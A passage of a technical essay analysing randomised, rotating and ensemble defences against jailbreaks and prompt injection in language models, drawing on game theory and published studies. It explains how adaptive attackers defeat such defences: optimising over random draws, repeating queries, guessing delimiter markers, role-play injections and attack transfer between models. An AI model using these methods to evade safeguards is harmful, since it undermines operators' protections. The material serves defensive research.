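In a Stackelberg game, one side commits and the other observes and responds. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) describes jailbreaking this way. The defender answers a prompt, and the attacker studies the answer before writing the next prompt. In this model, both sides see everything that has happened, and neither makes a secret choice. If the defender instead chose at random and kept the result secret, the attacker could learn the odds of each choice but not which one the defender had made.

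### A game with three filters

Suppose an operator has three filters, A, B and C, and an attacker has three attacks, each of which passes a different filter and is blocked by the other two. If the operator always uses filter A, an attacker who knows this sends the attack that passes A and succeeds every time. Switching permanently to B or C only changes which attack works.

A mixed strategy chooses among options at random, with a set probability for each. If the operator picks one of the three filters with equal probability for each request, any attack has a one-in-three chance of succeeding.

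No other probabilities would protect the operator better. The three probabilities add up to 1, so at least one filter has a probability of 1/3 or more, and the attacker can send the attack that passes it. With probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, for example, the attacker would succeed half the time. The attacker can also guarantee a success rate of 1/3 against any rule by picking one of the three attacks at random with equal probability. This rate is the value of the game, the result when both sides play as well as they can.

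The attacker's 1/3 chance of success applies to a single attempt. If the attacker tries five times and the operator makes a fresh draw each time, all five attempts fail with probability (2/3)^5, or 13%, so the attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. On average, a persistent attacker fails only twice before succeeding.

Those failures can help a monitor even if the attacker has prepared in private, because the random draw blocks even a perfectly prepared attack two times in three on the first attempt. If the operator could permanently exclude the attacker after one block, the attacker's overall chance of success would stay at one in three.

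The attacker must not be able to predict the draw. An operator who used the filters in the order A, B, C would use each a third of the time, but an attacker who noticed the order would succeed every time. Attempts must also be limited or have a downside for the attacker, who could otherwise repeat the same attack until it worked. The filters must also miss different attacks, because an attack that passes all three succeeds whichever one the operator draws.

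### Drawing one filter or running them all

The operator could instead run all three filters on every request and refuse any request that at least one of them flags. In the example, this blocks every attack, but it takes three times as much computation and causes more false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, the three together flag about 3%, while a single filter chosen at random flags 1%.

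A majority vote, which refuses a request if at least two filters flag it, would also block every attack in the example. Its false positive rate would be 0.03%, but an attack that passed two of the filters would defeat it. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) applies the same idea to randomised classifiers. The defender makes many random draws in advance, keeps them fixed and takes a majority vote over the resulting classifiers. With enough draws, the vote performs about as well as the randomised classifier, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. A defender with enough computing power may therefore not need a secret draw.

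Random choice is most useful when running every option would cost too much or cause too many false alarms. It also suits options that are hard to combine, such as two models that would write different answers.

How much a second filter adds depends on whether the two fail on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attack prompts that pass each filter, the share that pass both is

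p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the filters' failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated. If each filter lets through 30% of attack prompts, using both together lets through 9% when ρ is 0, 19.5% when it is 0.5, and 30% when it is 1. Choosing one of the two at random lets through 30% whatever ρ is, because the result is the average of the two filters' rates. Against a fixed stock of prompts, random choice is therefore no better than using either filter alone. It helps only against an attacker who would otherwise tailor the prompt to a filter known in advance.

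### Choosing the odds

Equal odds are best in the example because the three filters are equally good. In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) worked out the best odds for image classifiers that differ in strength. Their system picks one of several neural networks at random to classify each image. The idea comes from moving target defence, a computer-security approach that keeps changing what the attacker faces. They assume the attacker knows the networks and can learn the odds by watching the system.

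One test used three networks that read handwritten digits and three attacks, each tailored to one network. The table shows how often each attack caused an error. The last two rows are calculated from the others and come within a percentage point of the published results.

| Network used | Attack on convolutional network | Attack on perceptron | Attack on recurrent network | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
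| Convolutional network | 88% | 52% | 25% | 88% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 64% | 98% | 62% | 98% |
| Recurrent network | 64% | 76% | 90% | 90% |
| Equal draw | 72% | 75% | 59% | 75% |
| Best odds (27%, 6%, 67%) | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The best odds make all three attacks equally effective, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. With these odds, the defender rarely uses the perceptron, the weakest network. But the error rate is still 71%, because each attack also fools the other networks much of the time. When an attack found against one configuration also works on another, this is called transfer.

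Sengupta and colleagues measure how poorly attacks transfer with a score called differential immunity. For each attack, they take the gap between the highest and lowest error rates it causes and divide it by roughly the highest. The score is the smallest of these ratios. The three filters in the example would score 1, while the digit networks scored 0.29. Six networks that classify photographs scored 0.34. Choosing among these six at random gave 42% accuracy under attack, compared with about 20% for most of them individually.

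Choosing at random with the wrong odds can be worse than not randomising at all. When Sengupta and colleagues trained the digit networks to resist attacks, the best network had a worst-case error rate of 20%. Choosing among the three with equal odds would have raised the rate to 23%, because it would often have picked a weaker network. Based on the same figures, the best odds would be about 60% for the best network and 40% for the perceptron, which would lower the rate to 16%. The paper reports about 24% for its own method, but this is probably the result for equal odds. All of these rates depend on an attack that the team tested on only 20 images.

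The calculations also assume that the attacker must choose from a fixed list of attacks, each made for a single network. A real attacker could look for an attack that works on several networks at once.

### When the attacker aims at every option

In 2020, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that a random mixture of classifiers can outperform any fixed classifier. Their attacker makes small changes to images and incurs a small penalty for each image changed. Under these rules, no fixed classifier is a lasting defence, because retraining it against the best attack always makes a different attack the best.

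To build the mixture, the defender finds the best attack on an existing classifier and trains a second classifier to withstand that attack. The defender then uses the second classifier so rarely that attacks which fool only that classifier are not worth the effort. Attacks on the original classifier are still worthwhile, but they now sometimes fail. The proof applies only if attacks take the attacker some effort.

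Pinot and colleagues show the benefit of random choice with a handful of points near the line where a classifier changes its answer. An attacker can succeed on eight of them. Moving the line stops five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, which leaves seven. If the defender instead chooses between two classifiers at random with equal probability, two of the original attacks always work, six work half the time, and three new attacks also work half the time, for an average of 6.5 successes.

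They then built a mixture of classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. It classified 55% of images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained to resist attacks.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the test had used too weak an attack. That attack adjusted each image to increase the average error of the two classifiers. The adjustment could be a compromise that fooled neither classifier, even when another small change would have fooled one. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack instead works through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the mixture's expected accuracy.

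With one type of network, a single classifier got 45.7% of images right under attack. The mixture appeared to get 61.1% right under the old attack, but got only 40.7% right under the new one. It used its first classifier about 90% of the time, and 90% of 45.7% is 41.1%, so the second classifier contributed almost nothing. The defender would have done better to use the first classifier every time.

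Dbouk and Shanbhag ran a further test that closely resembles the example with three filters. They used three classifiers that another team had trained to have different weaknesses. Each classifier got about 87% of images right under attacks made for the others, but none right under attacks made for it. If those were the only attacks available, picking one of the three at random with equal probability should get about 58% right. Under the new attack, it got 14.9% right, so on average more than two of the three classifiers were wrong for each image. The attacks made for single classifiers had rarely worked on the others because nobody had designed them to.

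An attacker can often use the odds of a defender's random choices in this way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an earlier defence that resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had called an attack on all the random choices together "computationally impossible", but an attack that optimised the image over the whole range of choices got past the defence.

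In a later paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a draw between two classifiers helps. Let r₁ and r₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each classifier. Let d be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but not both with the same change. The draw beats the better classifier only if

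d > |r₁ − r₂|

If this condition holds, the defender should choose each classifier half the time, which gives the attacker a success rate of (r₁ + r₂ − d)/2. Otherwise, the defender should always use the better classifier. Suppose d is 30% and an attacker can fool each classifier on 40% of inputs. Choosing evenly at random lowers the success rate from 40% to 25%. If the attacker can instead fool the second classifier on 80% of inputs, the same random choice gives a success rate of 45%, compared with 40% for the first classifier alone.

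Choosing at random between two equally good classifiers can at best halve the attacker's success rate. Dbouk and Shanbhag expect d to be small in practice because attacks transfer between classifiers. They used the theory to train better mixtures, which were about as robust as existing systems that run all their classifiers on every image. Those systems need four to five times as much computation as a single classifier, so the main benefit of random choice in these experiments was that it needed less computation.

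### Do language-model safeguards have different blind spots?

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this in August 2026 with seven safeguards:

- two filters that look for unusual text;
- two probes that look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity;
- a guard model that classifies requests and answers;
- a system prompt that encourages refusal;
- a method that scrambles several copies of the request and takes a vote on the answers.

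Most of the results come from Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. An automated search tried to get it to answer 100 harmful requests and adapted its prompts to each safeguard.

Without safeguards, 74% of attacks succeeded. The guard model cut this to 3% and the scrambling method to 65%, while the other five made no clear difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared which requests got past each safeguard. For the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the model without any safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, so these figures are not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses. Much of the agreement arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was in place.

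Because the search wrote new prompts for each safeguard, those correlations do not show whether one prompt can defeat several safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this by giving every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786. Both text filters and both probes let nearly all of the prompts through, and the protected model then answered as it would have without the filters or probes. Choosing randomly among these four would therefore make almost no difference.

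The next table compares four ways of using the safeguards. Its last column covers 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. The row for the equal draw shows the attacker's best result with any of the eight sets of prompts, calculated from the results for single safeguards.

| Arrangement | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 8% |
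| Equal draw among all seven | 63% | 20% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven together | 2% | 83% |

The equal draw does badly because it uses the guard model only one time in seven. An equal draw among the other six would also do badly, letting about 74% of attacks succeed, compared with at most 64% for the scrambling method alone.

The problem with running all seven safeguards is that the guard model already stops nearly all the attacks, so the other six add little except wrongful refusals. Tested separately, the safeguards refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests between them, but together they refused 83. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers it, so combining them can cause refusals that none would cause alone. These interactions also weaken protection. Without the guard model, the other six together let 57% of attacks succeed, compared with the 47% expected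 from their separate results.

These figures may not apply to the safeguards of current commercial models, and the study did not test prompt injection. When the team repeated the tests on Llama 2, a model that refuses more readily, too few attacks succeeded for most comparisons to be informative.

The results also depend on the attacker. In another test on Vicuna, the attacker was a language model that read each reply and rewrote its own prompts. It tried about 24 prompts per request, compared with about 720 in the original search, and did worse against every safeguard except the guard model, where it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the original search. The system prompt that encourages refusal held this attacker to 7%, but the original search succeeded against it 75% of the time. An operator who knew only the second set of results might therefore have chosen the system prompt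 and had little protection against the original search. On these figures, the guard model still has the better worst case, but the operator could not have worked out what odds to use from either test alone.

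## Do randomised prompts, inputs and settings work in practice?

Randomising helps only if the options fail against different attacks and none is much weaker than the rest. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers tried four ways of getting such options without building several separate safeguards: drawing on several models' answers, altering the user's input, changing the model's sampling settings, and changing the wording around untrusted text. They reported large falls in attack success rates with all four. The three results from 2023 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest because they come from models much weaker than today's.

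### Choosing among several models' answers

In *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) built a system that draws its reply from the answers of several chatbots. Another model first analyses the query and the answers, and removes any that are unsafe or unresponsive. In a test with leading jailbreak prompts of the time, the attack success rate fell from 37.5% to 0%, and the refusal rate fell from 50% to 0%.

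The filter must have caused the fall by removing harmful answers, because choosing among models with equal probability only averages their attack success rates. If three of eight chatbots comply with a harmful request, a random choice among them still returns a harmful answer 37.5% of the time. An adaptive attacker would therefore target the filter, and the result doesn't show how well the filter would withstand that.

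The sample may also have been very small. Both starting percentages are whole eighths, which suggests that they are shares of about eight chatbots. Zero successes in eight cases would be compatible with a true success rate as high as about a third.

### Altering the input and taking a vote

*SmoothLLM*, which Robey, Wong and colleagues also published in 2023, exploits a weakness of jailbreaks produced by automated search. These often contain a finely tuned string of characters that stops working if a few characters change. The defence has three steps:

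1. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes some characters in each.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. The defence takes a vote. If most of the copies produce refusals, it treats the prompt as an attack.

Suppose a tuned jailbreak still works on 20% of prompt copies altered with typing errors. In a majority vote over five copies with independent results, it succeeds only 6% of the time. But a jailbreak that works on 80% of altered copies succeeds 94% of the time, so the vote protects the model only against attacks that typing errors usually break.

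Robey and colleagues reported attack success rates below 1% on several popular models. In 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a scrambling defence of the same kind, which cut the success rate of an adaptive search only from 74% to 65%. A jailbreak in ordinary language can survive many typing errors, and a search that adapts to the defence will tend to select prompts that do.

### Changing the sampling settings

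A language model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then draws one. Operators can adjust this draw. Temperature makes it more or less random, top-k limits it to the k likeliest words, and top-p limits it to the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to p. Chen, Guo and Yan (2024), in *FlexLLM*, changed these settings and the system prompt with every request:

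1. Before deployment, the operator tries 3,990 combinations of settings on harmful requests and gives each combination a weight based on the results.
2. ChatGPT rewrites the system prompt, changing up to ten words at a time, and the operator keeps the versions that withstand the harmful requests.
3. For each request, the system draws a combination of settings according to the weights and adds a system prompt from the pool.

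The published procedure seems to contain a mistake. It lowers a combination's weight if the model refused harmful requests under that combination, which would favour the least safe combinations.

Chen, Guo and Yan report that their defence, FlexLLM, cut attack success rates "from 74% to as low as 0%". The 74% comes from a model protected by a different defence, which had raised the attack's success rate from 10% with no defence. On Dolphin, the most vulnerable of the five small models tested, FlexLLM cut the average success rate of four attacks from 33% to 15%. On the other four models, the average was at most 9% even without a defence.

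A further experiment compared the full defence with two simpler versions. The table gives the average success rate of the same four attacks.

| Model | One fixed combination of settings | Settings changed at random | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 50.5% | 49.0% | 14.5% |
| Vicuna | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| Falcon | 10.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Guanaco | 5.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

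Changing the settings at random made a clear difference only on Falcon. The full defence did much better, probably because it used safer settings and system prompts. An operator might get the same benefit by finding the best combination and always using it, but the paper does not test this.

Chen, Guo and Yan took their attack prompts ready-made from earlier research. For an adaptive test, they considered attackers who tell the model to avoid phrases such as "I'm sorry", which the defence uses to recognise refusals. They ran two attacks on Llama 2 and neither succeeded, but neither had succeeded without the defence. Two of the paper's tables assign the same four Dolphin results to different attacks. If the second table is right, the defence raised one attack's success rate from 10% to 32%.

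### Changing the markers around untrusted text

An operator can put markers around untrusted text and tell the model not to obey anything between them. But an attacker who knows the closing marker can include it in the text, so that the words after it appear to come from the operator. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) proposed a defence called Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which changes the markers with every request. The agent's software draws a pair of markers from a list, puts the untrusted text between them, and inserts the same markers into the operator's instructions. It can also draw from several versions of those instructions.

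To build the list, Wang and colleagues tested 100 pairs of markers against strong injections and kept the best 20. A language model then produced variations on these, and the team selected 84 pairs. Long rows of ordinary symbols with a label such as "BEGIN" worked best, while emoji worked badly.

Suppose an attacker knows all n pairs and guesses one of them. If m is the average chance that an injection works despite a wrong guess, then

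success = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × m

Wang and colleagues found that m was at most about 5% for their 84 pairs, which gives a success rate of about 6.1%. Correct guesses account for 1.2 percentage points of this, and the other 4.9 come from injections that work without the right marker. A longer list cannot stop those injections.

The main test used 1,200 injections of 12 known types, each tried five times against an agent that summarised text. Wang and colleagues state that the defence stops over 98% of attacks, but it exceeded that rate on only two of the four models.

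| Model | Successful attempts, all types | Most successful type |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4 | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 8.2% | 33.4% |

The team did not test injections adapted to the defence, leaving that to future work. The main test also did not include an agent that always used the best pair of markers, so it does not show how much the random draw contributed.

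In a separate test on GPT-3.5, the attack success rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, ranging from 21% with the best of five versions to 95% with the worst. Choosing among the five at random, with equal probability, would have given 47%, more than twice the rate for the best version. The team used the best style of instruction in the main test.

### Finding an attack that works on most draws

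In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked a defence that randomly resizes and pads images by searching for changes to an image that work well on average across all the possible resizings and paddings. At each step, such an attack samples many random versions of the image and works out which small change would help most against each. It then averages these changes, so that those that help against only a few versions largely cancel out, leaving a change that helps against most of them.

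Attackers can do something similar with text by trying each candidate prompt several times and keeping the one that succeeds most often. The overall rate for Llama 3.3 is an average over twelve types of injection, but an attacker can choose the most effective type. In this test that was role play, which succeeded in one attempt in three, whatever markers the agent drew (see the last column of the table).

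The formula for guessing also assumes one guess per attempt. If an attacker could fit ten different closing markers into one text, the chance of including the right one would rise from 1.2% to 12%. An operator can prevent this by generating a long random string for each request instead of choosing a marker from a list. That would make guessing almost impossible, but it wouldn't make role play any less effective.

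### The model's own randomness

Even without a randomised defence, a model's random choice of words helps an attacker who needs only one success. Compare two models that each comply with 1% of harmful requests. One always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so 99% of prompts fail however often the attacker repeats them. The other has a 1% chance of complying on every attempt, whatever the prompt. An attacker who sends one prompt a hundred times has a 1% chance of success against the first model and a 63% chance against the second.

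More randomness can make this worse. Suppose a model starts its reply with either a refusal or an agreement, and the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of refusing. At temperature T, the odds become 99^(1/T) to 1:

| Temperature | Chance of agreeing | Attempts for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | about 6,800 |
| 1 | 1% | 69 |
| 2 | 9% | 8 |

Raising the temperature helps the defender if a jailbreak has already made the model more likely to agree than refuse. But a model with a 99% chance of agreeing at temperature 1 still has a 91% chance at temperature 2, and an attacker who gets a refusal can ask again.

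Chen, Guo and Yan show a prompt that the model began to answer under one combination of settings and refused under another. They show only one reply for each combination, both at a temperature of 0.9, so the difference could be due to chance.

The attacker also has to recognise a success. This is easy when failed attempts return refusals, which a simple program can discard, but harder when they return decoys or plausible mistakes.

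### Asking again to remove the noise

Repeated queries can also reveal information that a random defence is meant to hide. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, explain this with an image classifier that returns a score for each label. An attacker who wants a wrong label makes small changes to the image and keeps each one that reduces the margin, which is the gap between the current label's score and the next highest score.

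The defence reports a false margin without changing the winning label. For each true margin, it can report a higher or a lower value. Within a certain range, the higher value falls as the attacker gets closer to success, but the lower value rises. An attacker who does not know which value they are seeing cannot tell whether a change has helped.

If the defence chose between the two values at random for each query, the attacker could send the same image until both appeared. They could then follow the higher value, which always moves in the same direction as the true margin. Suppose the higher value appears with probability p. The first query shows one of the two values, and the expected number of further queries depends on which one it was:

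- With probability p it was the higher value, and the lower one takes another 1/(1 − p) queries on average.
- With probability 1 − p it was the lower value, and the higher one takes another 1/p queries.

The expected total is therefore

1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

When p is 0.5, this gives three queries. Fu and colleagues print a different formula, 1 + 1/(p(1 − p)), which gives five. Their formula overestimates the number of queries the attack needs by two for every value of p. The attack needs more queries when the odds are uneven, but still only about ten per image at p = 0.9.

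Fu and colleagues therefore recommend a version that uses the true margin to choose which value to report, so that the same image always gets the same answer. In their experiments, the random version did about as well as this fixed one. With one network, the most effective attack left 61% of images correctly classified in both cases. But none of the attackers sent an image repeatedly to see both values, so the experiments did not test the weakness that led the team to reject the random version.

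Many other defences add random noise to a score or an input, and an attacker can reduce the effect of the noise by averaging over repeated queries. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred queries.

Averaging takes longer when the attacker sees only whether a request passed. Suppose a randomised filter lets one version of a jailbreak through 30% of the time and another 40% of the time. The attacker has to send each version about 280 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A monitor that looks for similar requests has a good chance of detecting that many copies.

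### Fixing the draw for each input

An operator can make exact repetition useless by always using the same configuration for the same input. The software can choose the configuration by hashing the input together with a secret key. The attacker still cannot predict the choice, and sending the same input again reveals nothing new about it.

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) describes a defence against attackers who send many images to a classifier and train a copy on the probabilities it returns for each label. The basic defence distorts these probabilities without changing the top label, and makes no random choices. An optional version removes the limit on distortion for a random 10% of inputs, which can change the top label. It selects these inputs once, using a fixed seed, because an attacker could undo a fresh draw for each query by repeating the query.

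On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories, the basic defence reduced the copy's accuracy from 47.3% to 30.0%. The optional version reduced it to 25.9%, but also lowered the protected classifier's accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. An attacker who knew about the defence could ignore the probabilities and train only on the top labels, which gave the copy an accuracy of 38.5%.

With a fixed draw, an honest user who gets a wrong label gets it every time. Ullah and Khojasteh consider this arguably better than inconsistent answers, but if a language model's filter wrongly refuses a user, the user cannot get an answer by repeating the question. Suppose one of three filters wrongly flags a harmless question. If the operator draws a filter for each query, the user has a one-in-three chance of a refusal at first, but only a 4% chance of three refusals in a row. If the draw is fixed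 for each input, one such user in three can never get an answer to that exact question.

In return, the operator gets better protection against repeated attacks. In the earlier three-filter game, five attempts with fresh draws gave the attacker an 87% chance of success. With a fixed draw, the chance stays at 33% however often the attacker repeats the same text. But if the attacker can change the text without affecting the attack, such as by adding a space, each version gets a new draw, and five versions again give an 87% chance.

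The operator could give similar requests the same random draw by using a fingerprint that ignores small changes. Attackers would then have to reword their requests more thoroughly to get a new draw, but so would honest users trying to escape a wrongful refusal. If the operator instead fixed the draw for each account, rewording would never produce a new one. But an attacker with one account could then study a single configuration for as long as it stayed in use.

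## Does changing the configuration over time help?

Rotation, replacing the configuration on a schedule or after a number of queries, limits how long an attacker can study any one configuration. Computer-security researchers have studied the same idea for more than twenty years with a simpler secret, the location of a program's code in memory.

### Guessing a secret that keeps changing

Many attacks on ordinary programs work only if the attacker knows where a particular piece of code is in memory. Address-space randomisation hides this by choosing a random layout when the program starts. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) describes an attack on a web server that had 65,536 possible layouts. Each wrong guess crashed one part of the server, which then restarted with the same layout, so the attacker could try the layouts one by one. The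 attack took 216 seconds on average, at about 150 guesses a second.

Redrawing the layout after every guess would have helped surprisingly little. Suppose there are n equally likely secrets. If the secret stays the same, the attacker never repeats a wrong guess, and the right one is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between. The average number of guesses is

(1 + 2 + … + n)/n = (n + 1)/2

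If the defender redraws the secret from n possible values after each guess, a wrong guess rules nothing out. Every guess then has a 1/n chance of being right, and the attacker needs n guesses on average. That is less than twice as many as a fixed secret would take, however large n is. For the web server, the attack would have taken about seven minutes instead of three and a half.

Increasing the number of possible secrets helps far more than changing the secret over time. Shacham and colleagues expected newer, 64-bit computers to have at least 2^40 (about a trillion) possible layouts. At the same speed, an attacker would need more than a century on average to find even a fixed layout.

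### An attacker with only one attack

The doubling applies to attackers who can turn any correct guess into an attack. But redrawing helps an attacker who has only one working attack. Suppose an operator has ten configurations, each vulnerable to a different attack, and the attacker makes ten attempts from one account. The table gives the chance of at least one success.

| Attacks available | Same configuration throughout | New draw for each attempt |
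|---|---|---|
| One, which beats one configuration | 10% | 65% |
| Ten, one for each configuration | 100% | 65% |

As in the three-filter game, if the defender draws a configuration once and keeps it, an attacker with only one attack has at most a 1/n chance of success, however often they repeat it. Redrawing the configuration gives that attacker a new chance with each attempt. But redrawing hurts an attacker with ten attacks, because failures no longer help them narrow down the options.

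An operator who mainly fears ready-made attacks should therefore keep each account's configuration fixed, provided new accounts are hard to get, because each new account gives the attacker another randomly chosen configuration to try. The case for rotation depends on attackers learning from their earlier attempts.

### Attackers who learn a secret piece by piece

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) models an attacker who can learn a secret one part at a time. In its example, the secret has four parts, each with 256 possible values. Guessing all four parts at once would mean searching more than four billion combinations. An attacker who can tell when a single part is right needs at most 1,024 guesses, and 514 on average.

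If the defender redraws the whole secret after every m guesses, the attacker has to find all four parts within one run of m guesses. For runs of up to 256 guesses, the chance of this is

m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3) / (24 × 256⁴)

The next table applies the model to several values of m. The last column assumes the 150 guesses a second of the web-server attack.

| Secret redrawn after | Average guesses needed | Time needed |
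|---|---|---|
| Never | 514 | 3 seconds |
| 100 guesses | about 110,000 | 12 minutes |
| 50 guesses | about 930,000 | 1.7 hours |
| 25 guesses | about 8.5 million | 16 hours |
| 4 guesses | about 17 billion | 3.6 years |

Redrawing after every 100 guesses multiplies the number of guesses an attacker needs by more than 200, from 514 to 110,000. Evans and colleagues call redrawing after every 50 or 100 guesses ineffective because the attacker's chance of success soon exceeds 90%, which is fair for a server that answers 150 guesses a second. But an operator who monitors a hosted model has a much better chance of noticing 110,000 queries than 514.

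Redrawing the secret doesn't help against attacks that don't depend on it, such as the role-play injections that worked in one attempt in three whatever markers the agent drew. Redrawing also doesn't help if the attacker can get the system itself to supply the secret. If one request can leak the whole secret, the next can use it, so the defender would have to redraw it between the two.

Secrets can sometimes be redrawn very frequently without slowing the program too much. Evans and colleagues report that one kind of secret could be changed every tenth of a second with an average slowdown of 14%. They also suggest redrawing after a suspicious event, such as a crash or an alarm. Because an attacker might find a way to search without causing such events, they favour combining this with a regular schedule.

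### How much progress survives a change

In that model, each redraw makes everything the attacker has learned useless. Changing the system prompt probably makes much less of it useless, because an attack that nearly worked on the old prompt is a good starting point for attacking the new one.

Suppose a search against one configuration takes T queries, the operator rotates after every R queries, and a share τ of the attacker's progress survives each change. Just before each change, the attacker's progress, measured in queries, gets closer to

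R/(1 − τ)

but never passes it. Rotation therefore stops the search only if this limit is no greater than T. Take a search of 10,000 queries and a change after every 1,000. If nothing carries over, the attacker never gets more than a tenth of the way. If 80% carries over, the attacker gets about halfway. If 95% carries over, the attacker finishes after about 13,750 queries, so the rotation has added less than 40% to the work. This treats progress as steady, and a lucky attacker could finish sooner.

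Daily rotation would stop a 600,000-query search like those in the AI Security Institute's report, run at one query per second, only if less than about 86% of the attacker's progress survived each change. An attacker with a hundred accounts, each sending one query per second, would finish in under two hours, possibly before the first change, so rotating after a set number of queries is safer than rotating after a set number of days.

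None of the experiments described here measured τ directly. The nearest evidence comes from replaying finished attacks on other models. Jain and colleagues found that these replays worked 12% of the time. After the 2026 prompt-injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran a larger replay test with 2,679 successful attacks and 15 models.

How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, succeeded on Opus 4.5, though they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models. An attacker who expects rotation among several models should therefore practise on the most resistant one.

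Some attacks transferred to other scenarios and models with hardly any changes. One group of 63 nearly identical texts, which all presented the situation to the agent as a simulation, between them succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models from several companies. Transfer may have looked more common than it otherwise would because participants could carry a method from one model to the next during the competition, but real attackers can do that too.

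Replacing a model with its successor gave better results. Of the collected attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which no participant had attacked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model it replaced. A smaller change, having Kimi K2 reason before answering, made less difference. The attacks worked 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it. Most rotation would involve small changes of this kind, because operators can't obtain a new model every week.

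### Retiring models after a set number of queries

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, tried to produce a steady supply of new models for classifying images. Their system makes a pool of models from one base model:

1. It copies the base model several times and makes small random changes to the internal numbers of each copy.
2. It retrains each copy on a differently altered set of images, which restores the accuracy lost in the first step and makes the copies less alike.
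3. It trains some of the copies to resist attacks.

Every copy classifies each incoming image, and the system returns the most confident copy's answer. After a set number of queries, the system retires the whole pool and switches to another prepared in advance. The query limit can't be too low, because the operator needs time to make the next pool.

On a service with ten million requests a day, a limit of one million requests per pool would mean ten pools a day. An attacker sending one query a second would get about 8,600 queries against each pool. An attacker sending queries faster would get more, but would also use up the pool sooner.

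In tests on two standard sets of small images, Morphence resisted five attacks better than a single classifier trained to resist them. Two of these attacks assumed full access to the model. But all the pools come from the same base model, and Amich and Eshete expected attacks to transfer easily between the copies, so they added the separate retraining. An attacker who knew the design could make pools from a similar base model and look for an image that fools most of them. Attackers have beaten other randomised classifiers in a similar way.

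### Replacing a secret that someone may have stolen

An operator often doesn't know whether an attacker has already succeeded. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this situation as a game between two players who both want to control something, such as a password. The attacker takes control by stealing the password, and the defender takes it back by replacing it. Each move lowers the score of the player who makes it, and neither player can see who is in control without making a move.

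Suppose the defender replaces the password every D days and the attacker steals it every A days, where A is at least as long as D and the two schedules are unrelated. The attacker steals the password in a fraction D/A of the defender's periods and, on average, holds it for half of each of those periods, so the attacker holds the password for a fraction D/(2A) of the time. If the defender replaces it daily and the attacker steals it weekly, that is 7%. If the schedules are swapped, the attacker holds the password 93% of the time.

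Fast replacement can also make the attacker give up. If the defender replaces the password every D days, each theft gives the attacker D/2 days of control on average. If a theft is worthwhile only when it gives at least three days of control, the attacker has no reason to steal the password once the defender replaces it more often than every six days. The defender benefits from this only if replacing the password takes few resources.

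Replacing a password on a regular schedule fails if the attacker learns when the last replacement happened, because the attacker can then steal the new password immediately after each change. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender can prevent this by choosing the intervals at random from an exponential distribution. The chance of a replacement in the next hour is then always the same, so knowing when the last one happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next.

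These results support rotation even when nobody has noticed an attack, which is an advantage over updates learned from observed attacks. But a jailbreak differs from a password in two ways. First, the attacker can usually see that a jailbreak has stopped working and start on a new one. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) analyses a version of the game in which the attacker sees each replacement, as happens when a stolen encryption key expires. Second, and more importantly, an old jailbreak may still work after a change or need only small repairs, whereas an old password is worthless. Breaking in again then takes far less effort than the first time, so the defender has to make changes much more often to drive the attacker away.

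### How many fresh secrets are enough?

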